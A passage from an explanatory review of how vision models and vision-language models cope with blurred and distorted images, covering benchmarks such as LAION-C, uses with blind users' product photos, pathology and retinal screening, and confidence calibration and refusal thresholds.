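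The reason a model tolerates blur matters little for sorting slightly out-of-focus holiday photographs. It matters more for kinds of blur that are rare on the web, and for objects that seldom appear there out of focus, because tolerance of blur transferred poorly between categories in Yoshihara and colleagues' experiments.

### Six distortions that are rare on the web

None of LAION-C's six distortions is a blur. "Mosaic" replaces each tile of a photograph with another photograph of similar average colour. "Vertical lines" redraws the picture in short strokes, each in the average colour of the area it covers. "Glitched" shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours. "Luminance checkerboard" brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. "Geometric shapes" and "stickers" cover the picture with coloured figures or small pieces of other photographs, which hide 62 to 93%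 of the object, depending on the strength of the distortion.

Nineteen students classified 11,400 of these pictures in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the earlier tests, then chose from 16 categories. Each student saw 300 pictures with one distortion and 300 with another, so only about six people saw each distortion. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and also gave a subset of the pictures to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five distortion strengths. The last column gives the highest score among the 16 vision models with individually published results.

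| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Best vision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 51 | 58 | 28 | 43 | 54 |
| Vertical lines | 44 | 55 | 19 | 45 | 58 |
| Glitched | 71 | 79 | 21 | 65 | 78 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53 | 63 | 23 | 80 | 99 |
| Geometric shapes | 34 | 40 | 21 | 54 | 81 |
| Stickers | 29 | 36 | 7 | 37 | 53 |

The scores are low partly because the researchers made the strongest level of each distortion so hard that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess. In the first three rows, the best people and the best models score about the same. With 300 pictures per person for each distortion, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance. The best models are far ahead in the other three rows. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, scores well below the average person in every row.

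These results are the best evidence that recent models have learned more than how to cope with common distortions such as blur, noise and compression. Otherwise, they should have done about as badly as ResNet-50 on glitched pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that the models got their large leads in the last two rows by using the small parts of the background that remain visible, such as a patch of water around a hidden boat, so these leads may not reflect better recognition of objects. They also suggest that some models benefit from having practised filling in hidden parts of pictures during training. That can't be the full explanation, because BEiT-v2 trained in this way and scored only 12% on geometric shapes.

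Of the six, the mosaics most directly test the use of coarse and fine information, because they keep the overall layout while all the fine detail is false. The best person scored slightly higher on them than any listed model, and GPT-4o scored below the average person. GPT-4o once classified a mosaic of a fruit as a butterfly, and its answer cited the many small pictures of butterflies. Vision-language models made the same kind of mistake with words hidden in the broad pattern of a scene.

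The models match people's accuracy, but they still don't fail on the same pictures as people. Their error consistency with people was at most about 0.45, in the same range as that of older networks.

### A common scale of difficulty

Comparisons across distortions have another problem, which is that their strengths are in different units. A blur of σ = 5 and a contrast of 5% have nothing in common except the number. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose to measure every distortion by how much it lowers people's accuracy. They first convert an accuracy a into its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. The difficulty score is then

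Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

where l_d is the average logit for the distorted pictures, l_u the average for undistorted ones, and s_u the standard deviation for undistorted ones. In the model-vs-human data, l_u is 2.14, an accuracy of about 89%, and s_u is 0.28. If people are right on 63% of pictures at some level of distortion, the logit is 0.53 and the score is (0.53 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −5.7. Pure guessing among 16 categories gives about −17.

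A statistical program used this score to sort all the conditions into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. People do no better than chance in the extreme group, so whether a model agrees with them there means little. Many papers average results over all strengths of a distortion, which mixes such conditions with useful ones.

In the benchmark's blur test, people's accuracy at σ = 1 was not measurably different from their accuracy on sharp pictures, and at σ = 40 they were guessing. Xu and colleagues plot the accuracies in between without listing them, but their significance tests allow rough estimates if each level had 640 answers (four people with 160 pictures each). On that assumption, people were right about 63% of the time at σ = 5, 59% at σ = 7, 38% at σ = 10 (six times the rate expected from guessing) and 20% at σ = 15.

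Most of the 31 models were more accurate than people on sharp or barely blurred pictures, but people were often more accurate under the strong blur of the far group. Xu and colleagues tested different models from those in LAION-C, which may explain why the two papers' results seem to conflict. All the convolutional networks they tested, and most of the vision transformers, were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Only the vision-language models, versions of CLIP and BLIP, were trained on large collections of captioned pictures. The result therefore confirms that ImageNet-trained networks still have trouble with strong blur, but it is much weaker evidence about models trained on web data.

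Averaged over all distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers in the near group, but less human-like errors in the far group. The paper's introduction mistakenly reverses this result, but the rankings are clear. For blur, however, transformers made more human-like errors than convolutional networks even in the near group. Under strong blur, error consistency with people was close to zero for convolutional networks and exceptionally high for the vision-language models.

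Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers chose the same wrong category for pictures they both got wrong, again correcting for chance. People agreed with each other fairly often under strong blur, presumably because a blurred object can look like one particular other thing. Of the three distortions compared in detail (blur, removal of coarse structure, and low contrast), blur produced the largest gap between people's agreement with each other and the models' agreement with people. A person checking a model's answers on badly blurred pictures would therefore often find its mistakes hard to understand, even on pictures that the person also found difficult.

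### What mild blur costs CLIP and DINOv2

CLIP and DINOv2 are foundation models, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs can use for many tasks. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures, and Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million pictures without captions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested both on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. CLIP chose the category whose name best matched the picture, while DINOv2 had an extra layer trained on labelled examples. These are the accuracies, in percent, averaged over several strengths of each distortion:

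| Pictures | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Defocus | 60.1 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Frosted glass | 59.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 87.3 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Random pixel noise | 66.0 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 89.7 |

Of the nine changes tested, defocus lowered DINOv2's score on ImageNet the most, by 4.4 points. Frosted glass did more harm than defocus to CLIP's score on ImageNet, and frost, which covers the picture with ice crystals, did more harm to both models' scores on Food101. Blur was always among the three most harmful changes.

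The losses are smaller than the 37 points that ResNet-50 lost to defocus on ImageNet-C, but the blur was also much weaker. Its size parameter ranged from 1 to 5, whereas ImageNet-C uses disks with radii from 3 to 10 pixels. If the parameter is also a radius in pixels, the blur was equivalent to a σ between 0.5 and 2.5. On Food101, even this mild blur more than doubled the error rate, from 8.0 to 18.3% for CLIP and from 5.9 to 13.0% for DINOv2. Many dishes share a shape and differ in their surface, so blur removes the detail that distinguishes them.

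Liu and colleagues also measured how much a model's list of numbers changes when a picture changes. They treated each list as a point in space and found the smallest ball that contains the points for all versions of a picture. A radius of 0 means that the model's output is the same for every version. The likelihood of misclassification rose roughly linearly with the radius.

By this measure, a model's design matters as well as its exposure. OpenAI released CLIP in two designs, vision transformers and ResNets, both trained on captioned web pictures. The transformers' output shifted less than that of similarly sized ResNets under all nine changes and on every set of pictures. Size had no consistent effect. Larger versions of CLIP were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 was more stable than the smaller one.

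Stability is useful only if the model can still tell pictures apart. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP further so that its output for a compressed picture would match its output for the uncompressed one. When this was the only goal, its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.16%, about the level of guessing, probably because the easiest way to meet that goal is to give every picture the same output. When the training also rewarded staying close to the original model, the output became more stable and accuracy remained at 68.0%.

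### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures combine a vision model of this kind with a language model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 openly available ones, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They altered the pictures in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths. Their main results are averages over nine of the models. With unaltered pictures, these nine each answered between 85 and 91% of questions correctly on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures.

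Gaussian blur did fairly little harm. Even at the strongest setting, a radius of 2.5 pixels, it was not among the five most harmful alterations for any of the nine models. Surprisingly, frosted glass did the most harm in its mildest version, which lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average. In the Qwen3-VL family, for example, the losses were 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points from mildest to strongest.

Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that the visible severity of a distortion is a poor guide to its effect on a model. A more specific explanation is that the frosted-glass distortion swaps nearby pixels and blurs them, but the published settings increase only the blur. More blur would smooth over the false detail that the swaps create, so the models would do better for the same reason that they could read hidden words after the researchers shrank the pictures. Nobody has tested this directly,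 but it would be easy to test by varying the swaps and the blur separately.

The largest losses came from resampling and geometric changes. The models lost up to 29 points under elastic distortion, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber, and between 26 and 34 points when pictures were enlarged by a factor of 6, the highest setting. The loss from enlargement is puzzling, because enlarging a picture doesn't remove any information. Saxena and colleagues attribute it to artefacts of the enlargement, but the models may also handle very large pictures badly, or later processing may have cropped or shrunk them. When pictures were reduced to 15% of their width and height, which leaves about 2% of the pixels, the models lost only 5 to 10 points, depending on the family.

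On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, the losses were mostly smaller, but the models also gained less from seeing the pictures, only 12 points of accuracy on average compared with 47 on MMBench.

A much smaller experiment in Erol (2026), *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, seems to show that Qwen2.5-VL-7B (7 billion parameters) tolerates blur completely. The model was right on 97 of 100 pictures both before and after a blur of σ = 2. A version compressed from 16 to 4 bits per parameter fell from 100 correct answers to 97. Erol concludes that compression makes the model slightly more sensitive to blur.

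The experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion. The blur used a 5 by 5 pixel window, which cuts the Gaussian off at one standard deviation, so the actual σ was about 1.3 pixels. The pictures came from collections in which photographs are typically around 640 pixels wide. At that size, the blur is equivalent to a σ of less than 0.5 in a 224-pixel image, which people would hardly notice. Erol also chose the 100 pictures because the compressed model and a smaller one had both answered correctly. The compressed model therefore started at 100% and could only get worse, while the uncompressed one could gain some answers as it lost others. Three changed answers out of 100 could also easily be due to chance.

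Tests with shrunken pictures cover a wider range of detail, and include two commercial models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, asked 1,200 questions about pictures at 12 sizes. The questions covered text, mathematics and reasoning as well as recognition, so many of them required fine detail. The table gives the accuracy of five of the eight models, in percent, by the length of the picture's longer side in pixels:

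| Model | 112 | 224 | 448 | 672 | 1,344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0 | 48.2 | 57.1 | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 47.4 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 | 44.5 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 59.9 |
| InternVL2.5 | 40.3 | 46.0 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

Halving the images' longer side from 1,344 to 672 pixels lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points. At 112 pixels, with less than 1% of the original pixels, the models' accuracy fell by 12 to 24 points. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing, since many of the questions were multiple choice. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so these figures don't show the limits of current systems.

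Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy of the five models at full size and the lowest at 112 pixels. It processes each picture at its own size, so it divides a small picture into fewer patches. InternVL2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision cut large pictures into pieces and add a reduced copy of the whole, and they lost less accuracy when the pictures shrank. Enlarging the small pictures with a program that fills in plausible detail improved accuracy more than adding a white border did. Further training on a balanced mixture of sizes also made accuracy more stable, including on kinds of pictures absent from that training.

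## Blurred photographs in clinics, laboratories and the homes of blind users

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added the blur themselves and knew the right answer. In practical use, the blur comes from an unsteady hand, a badly focused microscope or a dim room, and someone may act on the classifier's answer without knowing whether it is right. The harm then depends on the classifier's accuracy, on who can see that the picture is blurred, and on whether the program gives its best guess, gives no answer or prompts the user for another picture.

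### Products photographed by blind people

Many blind people identify tins, packets and bottles by photographing them with an app that describes the picture. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States who regularly use such tools. About two-thirds said they would mostly rely on AI alone to read a food label, and 45% would for a medication label, even though several of the tools warn against it. Privacy is one reason, since some people are embarrassed to discuss personal matters with a sighted helper. When safety mattered most, 53% preferred human help.

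Garg and colleagues then tested four vision-language models on pictures from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people. Five crowdworkers had tried to describe each picture and had marked its faults. The researchers kept 1,859 pictures that showed a single packaged product and that at least three workers could describe. Of these, 729 had no faults. In the other 1,130, at least four workers had marked a fault, such as blur, rotation or framing that cut off part of the product.

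Four researchers identified the product, brand and variety in every picture, sometimes by searching online, and dropped the pictures they couldn't identify. They counted a model's caption as correct only if it gave all three details and contained no serious mistake. These are the results, in percent:

| Faults | Pictures | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
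| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| All faulty pictures | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

GPT-4.1's error rate was 1.5% on pictures without faults and 21.7% on pictures whose only fault was blur. Pictures with more than one fault are harder still, and they made up 59% of the faulty pictures.

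Sighted people could identify every product in the test, so the blur had not removed the information needed to do so. But their performance can't be compared with the models' scores, because the researchers had unlimited time and a search engine. The test is also easier than daily use, because it leaves out pictures that nobody could identify. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible.

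The need for fine detail probably explains more of the models' errors than a lack of blurred training pictures does. In examples from Garg and colleagues, the models could often read a large brand name but missed the flavour or variety in smaller print. Mild blur did similar harm to the recognition of dishes in Food101. Garg and colleagues suggest that the models trained on sharp pictures and never learned to handle blur. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because web collections contain plenty of blurred photographs, as the work on LAION-C showed.

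One blurred picture shows a can of Great Value light red kidney beans, which GPT-4.1 identified correctly. Gemini described a can of Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama a can of Great Value tomato soup, and Molmo a can of turkey chili. The wrong captions are as specific as the right one. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked for the brand and variety and told the models to avoid vague language.

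A sighted person who received the caption about strawberries would see at once that the picture was blurred, and could look at the can. A blind person can do neither, and cans of different foods feel much alike. In an earlier experiment with food packages, cited by Garg and colleagues, blind participants noticed only half of a program's mistakes, even after several attempts. Absurd mistakes are the easiest to catch, such as the description of green beans as spark plugs that one person in the survey had heard. Plausible mistakes are more dangerous. An app identified canned pears as peaches for someone whose husband is severely allergic to peaches. More than half of the participants said they rarely or never checked product captions with a sighted person.

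Some apps prompt users to take a better picture. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps to guide the camera towards an object or its barcode, and Be My AI may suggest taking another photograph or calling a volunteer. Of the participants who commented on the beeps, 14 were positive and 27 were negative or had mixed feelings. For Be My AI's suggestions, 26 were positive and 21 were negative or mixed. A common complaint was that the app reported a bad photograph without explaining how to fix it. Only six of the 86 participants were very or extremely confident that they would know what was wrong with a photograph. Most already needed two or three photographs per product, and some have a physical disability that makes it hard to hold the camera steady.

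Wrong answers and requests for another picture therefore both burden the blind user. Garg and colleagues recommend that models leave out only the details they are uncertain about. Llama's caption for the kidney beans had the right brand, for example, so it would have been useful to give the brand and say that the contents were unreadable. Telling a model to decline when it is uncertain doesn't work reliably. In earlier research on similar pictures, the best such prompt reached only 78% accuracy.

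### Cells in pictures 40 pixels wide

Pathologists examine stained slices of tissue under a microscope, and software can help by identifying individual cells. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues, 2026) tested how blur affects this task. The dataset contained 185,432 labelled cells from 303 people with colorectal cancer. Each image was 40 by 40 pixels and contained one or a few cells, which the classifier had to assign to one of 16 types.

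The researchers compared small networks trained from scratch on these cells with large pretrained ones. The best small network was a vision transformer with 1.9 million weights. The best large one was UNI, a pathology model with 303 million weights, whose final layers they trained further on the cells. They scored the models by macro-F1. For each cell type, this score combines the share of those cells that the model labels correctly with the share of its labels for that type that are correct. The results are then averaged over all types, and a perfect score is 1.

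The table shows the results of blurring the pictures to imitate an out-of-focus microscope, before shrinking them to 40 pixels. The second column gives the equivalent blur for a 224-pixel image.

| σ in a 40-pixel picture | Equivalent σ at 224 pixels | Small transformer | UNI | Small ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
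| 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The scores hardly changed up to σ = 0.4 and then fell quickly, which Kagiyama and colleagues call "threshold-like". The size of the pictures probably explains much of this. The finest pattern these pictures can hold repeats every two pixels. By the formula for Gaussian blur, it keeps 45% of its amplitude at σ = 0.4 but only 4% at σ = 0.8, so the weakest blurs removed very little. Each blur was also twice as strong as the one before, so a smooth decline could look like a threshold.

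UNI resisted blur no better than the small transformer. It lost 0.10 at σ = 0.8 and 0.31 at σ = 1.6, while the small transformer lost 0.08 and 0.34. The ResNet lost the least but was much less accurate on sharp pictures. The comparison slightly disadvantages UNI, which had trained on larger pictures and received these cells enlarged from 40 to 224 pixels. None of the networks had trained on blurred cells, although such training might help here as it did with VGG-16. The scores for sharp pictures may also be too high, because the researchers split the cells into training and test sets at random, apparently without keeping each patient's cells in the same set.

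These pictures have more pixels than Torralba's 32-pixel thumbnails, but a picture of a single cell has almost none of the context that helped people recognise those scenes. Different types of cell can have similar outlines, so a classifier has to use finer differences in structure and staining. A person may easily recognise a slightly blurred slide as bowel tissue, but that does not show that the picture retains the detail the software needs to identify the kind of immune cell present.

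A pathologist who looked at the slide could notice the blur, but this kind of software classifies cells by the thousand, and nobody is likely to check each one. The classifiers in the experiment had no option to reject an image, so they assigned every cell to one of the 16 types however blurred it was. In medical use, errors that changed a diagnosis or a choice of treatment could harm the patient. Taking another picture would be easy, though, because the tissue stays on the glass slide and the laboratory can usually refocus and scan it again.

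### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Clinics screen for it by photographing the back of the eye. In Thailand, nurses took the photographs and sent them to specialists elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google developed a system that could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used the system in 11 clinics.

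Unlike the captioning models and the cell classifiers, this system did not grade pictures below a set quality. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that it rejected more than a fifth of them. That is about right as an average, but the rate varied widely, probably because conditions differed between clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8 to 39% for the Thai trial. Some of the rejected pictures were too dark rather than blurred.

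A fifth is not unusual for such photographs. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* tested eight types of camera that work without drops to widen the pupil, and 21% of its 19,408 photographs were ungradable. So the high rate in Thailand doesn't prove that the system was too strict. An earlier study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, compared Google's algorithm with regional human graders on Thai photographs. The algorithm and the graders sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was good enough to grade, and expert adjudicators who reviewed a sample of these disputes sided with the algorithm 71% of the time.

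The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and were frustrated when the system rejected pictures in which they could see no sign of disease. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing a picture to get it accepted. They also had to upload every attempt over the clinic's internet connection, which took 60 to 90 seconds per picture, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. If the system still rejected the picture, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work.

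The nurses and the system disagreed partly because the nurses judged whether a picture showed disease, while the system assessed whether it was clear enough to rule disease out. Both assessments could be correct, because the blurred part of a picture could hide small signs of damage. As with the cells, a picture can look good enough to a person and still lack necessary detail.

The researchers first changed what happened after a refusal. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review the ungradable pictures alongside the patient's medical records, so that patients travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary. This made refusals much less of a burden on patients without any change to the model. The team also began holding workshops with nurses and specialists at future sites to plan how the system would fit into their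 work.

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between 2018 and 2020. The deep-learning system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the regional specialists who checked every picture as a safety measure. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

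The system has since spread much further. Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report more than a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes. Ungradable pictures are still common. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, found that 13% of a random sample of 4,537 patients from the Indian clinics had no gradable photograph. The system's sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 96% for severe disease apply only to the other 87%.

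People also still play a part in screening programmes elsewhere. In the arrangement researchers evaluated for England, software screens the photographs first, then human graders examine every picture it marks as diseased and a sample of those it clears. A review in Retinal Physician supports this arrangement but lists image quality among the practical obstacles.

### Refusing a usable picture or answering on an unusable one

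A quality check can make both kinds of mistake. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a different commercial system in India, where field workers went from house to house with a handheld camera and photographed 20,489 eyes. The system accepted 91% of the gradable eyes and rejected 65% of the ungradable ones. Of the eyes it rejected, 59% really were ungradable. Together, these rates imply roughly the following numbers for every 1,000 eyes:

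| | System accepted | System rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gradable | 766 | 74 |
| Ungradable | 56 | 104 |

The 74 people whose usable pictures were rejected face a delay, and perhaps an unnecessary journey. The 56 whose unusable pictures were accepted face a worse risk, because the system may miss damage to their eyes and they may not be screened again for a year or more. That is a good reason to prefer a strict check, provided that patients get useful follow-up after a refusal. If the only option is a distant appointment, some patients won't go, so a refusal can also leave disease undetected. Taking another photograph doesn't always help, because a cataract can blur every picture of the retina. In that case the patient needs to see a doctor.

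Blur was the only fault in 143 of the blind users' pictures. If GPT-4.1 had refused to caption all of them, it would have withheld 112 correct captions to prevent 31 wrong ones. Llama would have withheld 71 correct captions to prevent 72 wrong ones. More than one in five of GPT-4.1's captions was wrong, which someone looking for soup would probably accept but someone checking a medicine or an allergen would not. The limit for refusing a blurred picture should therefore depend on what the person needs to know, and setting it well requires confidence scores that remain accurate on blurred pictures.

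A pathology laboratory can be stricter about blur because it can rescan a slide without calling the patient back. But it shouldn't discard the blurred cells and count the rest. Blur often affects a whole region of a slide, and if that region contains more of one type of cell than other regions do, leaving it out would distort the count even if the software classified every remaining cell correctly.

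## Confidence scores on blurred images and how to set a limit of use

A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably fall as fast as its accuracy when images are blurred, though newer models have produced different results from those in the first large tests in 2019. If confidence did fall that fast, setting a limit would be easy, because the program could reject any image with a low confidence score and nobody would need to measure the blur.

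### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used to compare older and newer networks. It sorts a classifier's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

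The sum runs over all bins. |B| is the number of answers in a bin, n is the total number of answers, acc(B) is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and conf(B) is their average confidence. Suppose one bin holds 600 of 1,000 answers, with an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% correct, and a second bin holds the other 400, with an average confidence of 0.65 and 50% correct. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

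Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet was much more confident than accurate, while a five-layer network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They choose the constant using held-out photographs. Accuracy stays the same because the scaling doesn't change which class the network predicts, only its confidence.

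A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence can help catch errors. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and its confidence is always 0.8, its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Erol found nearly constant confidence in the compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which stayed at about 0.999 throughout a set of questions about photographs but answered only 55.6% of them correctly. Many researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

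### Older and newer classifiers

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with 16 types of distortion, including Gaussian blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortions got stronger. With temperature scaling, the model was well calibrated on undistorted photographs, but its calibration error rose significantly under strong distortion.

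Ensembles gave the most reliable confidence scores on blurred images. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, in this case ten, each trained separately from different random starting weights. In a test on smaller pictures, five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage. It probably arises because the predictions of separately trained networks tend to match on familiar pictures and differ on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average confidence where it should be lower.

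*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that vision transformers were better calibrated than earlier networks, including on distorted pictures. However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found them underconfident on ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older vision transformer that classified 81.8% correctly. The newer models' ECE fell as distortion increased.

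Distortion lowered these models' accuracy faster than their confidence, as it had in 2019, but they were underconfident on ordinary photographs, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that had partly offset this effect of distortion. It cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary photographs to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest distortion severity and by 0.034 at the highest, compared with no correction. The figures for distorted images are averages over 19 distortions, only some of which are blurs.

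Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models and tested them on changes that occur in practice, such as a new scanner or a different way of staining tissue. Models that started from large pretrained ones, such as CLIP and DINOv2, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of the pretrained models were the best calibrated. But methods that improved calibration on changed images often made it worse on unchanged ones.

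Pretraining on images from the same field doesn't guarantee good calibration either. A 2026 paper on satellite images, also titled *Beyond accuracy* like the paper on error consistency, found that models pretrained on satellite data had a higher ECE than models pretrained on general photographs in all 15 combinations of distortion and severity. Hekler and colleagues also found that the ranking of models on ImageNet didn't hold for four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers. A laboratory or clinic therefore can't rely on a published benchmark for a model's calibration.

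### Letting a vision-language model decline

A vision-language model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to the words of its answer or by the number it gives when asked how sure it is. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the two scores on degraded pictures. The word probabilities detected errors with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while the stated numbers did no better than chance. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), the stated numbers had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.69 for three set-ups that were all about 90% accurate. Users of commercial chatbots often can't see the word probabilities, which leaves them with only the stated numbers.

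Even the word probabilities stop working when little of the picture is left. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models to identify an object in a red box from four options. Fog weakens coarse and fine structure alike, so it isn't a substitute for a blur test, but it does show whether confidence follows the loss of information. These are the results when visibility was 7.8 metres, in percent:

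| Model | Accuracy | Confidence from word probabilities | Stated confidence | Declined as "too unclear" | Declined with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38 | 82 | 90 | 85 | 53 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41 | 85 | 72 | 95 | 88 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31 | 68 | 92 | 97 | 85 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36 | 82 | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28 | 39 | – | 100 | 99 |

The last two columns come from separate runs in which the researchers added a fifth option. In one, the option gave the unclear image as the reason for not answering, and in the other it was "I don't know". Four of the models had confidence scores that stayed high while their accuracy fell towards the 25% expected from guessing, yet they mostly declined to answer when the fifth option was available. The wording of the option made a large difference for Qwen3-VL-2B. SmolVLM2 declined almost everything, including 96% of the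 clear photographs when the option mentioned an unclear image. When the question required a yes or no, the other four models hardly ever declined and, in the thickest fog, nearly always answered "no".

The AUROC of Qwen3-VL-2B's word probabilities was 0.98 in light fog, 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 2 metres, so its confidence could still rank answers while much of the picture was visible. But in thick fog or murky water, only 45% of its answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct, so a threshold chosen on clear pictures would have accepted many wrong answers. All five models are small, and larger ones may do better.

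Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, had more success letting models decline to classify a picture. They gave six models, including GPT-4o-mini, 1,000 ImageNet photographs with increasing amounts of noise, defocus blur or other distortion. When the models had to pick a category, accuracy fell as the distortion increased. When the prompt also allowed "unknown" for very ambiguous pictures, the models declined more often as the distortion increased and were nearly always right on the pictures they did classify. Two older models rarely declined unless they described the picture first.

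The same method failed on specialised pictures. On 5,000 photographs of galaxies, the option to decline barely improved accuracy, even for galaxies whose type volunteers disagreed about. On heart recordings, GPT-4o-mini declined too often. Wang and Nalisnick mixed 1,000 genuine recordings with 500 meaningless line drawings, and the model rejected every drawing. But only 36% of its rejections were drawings, so it must also have rejected nearly 900 genuine recordings. A model apparently needs fairly good knowledge of a subject to identify pictures that are too poor to judge.

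### Answers that survive the blur

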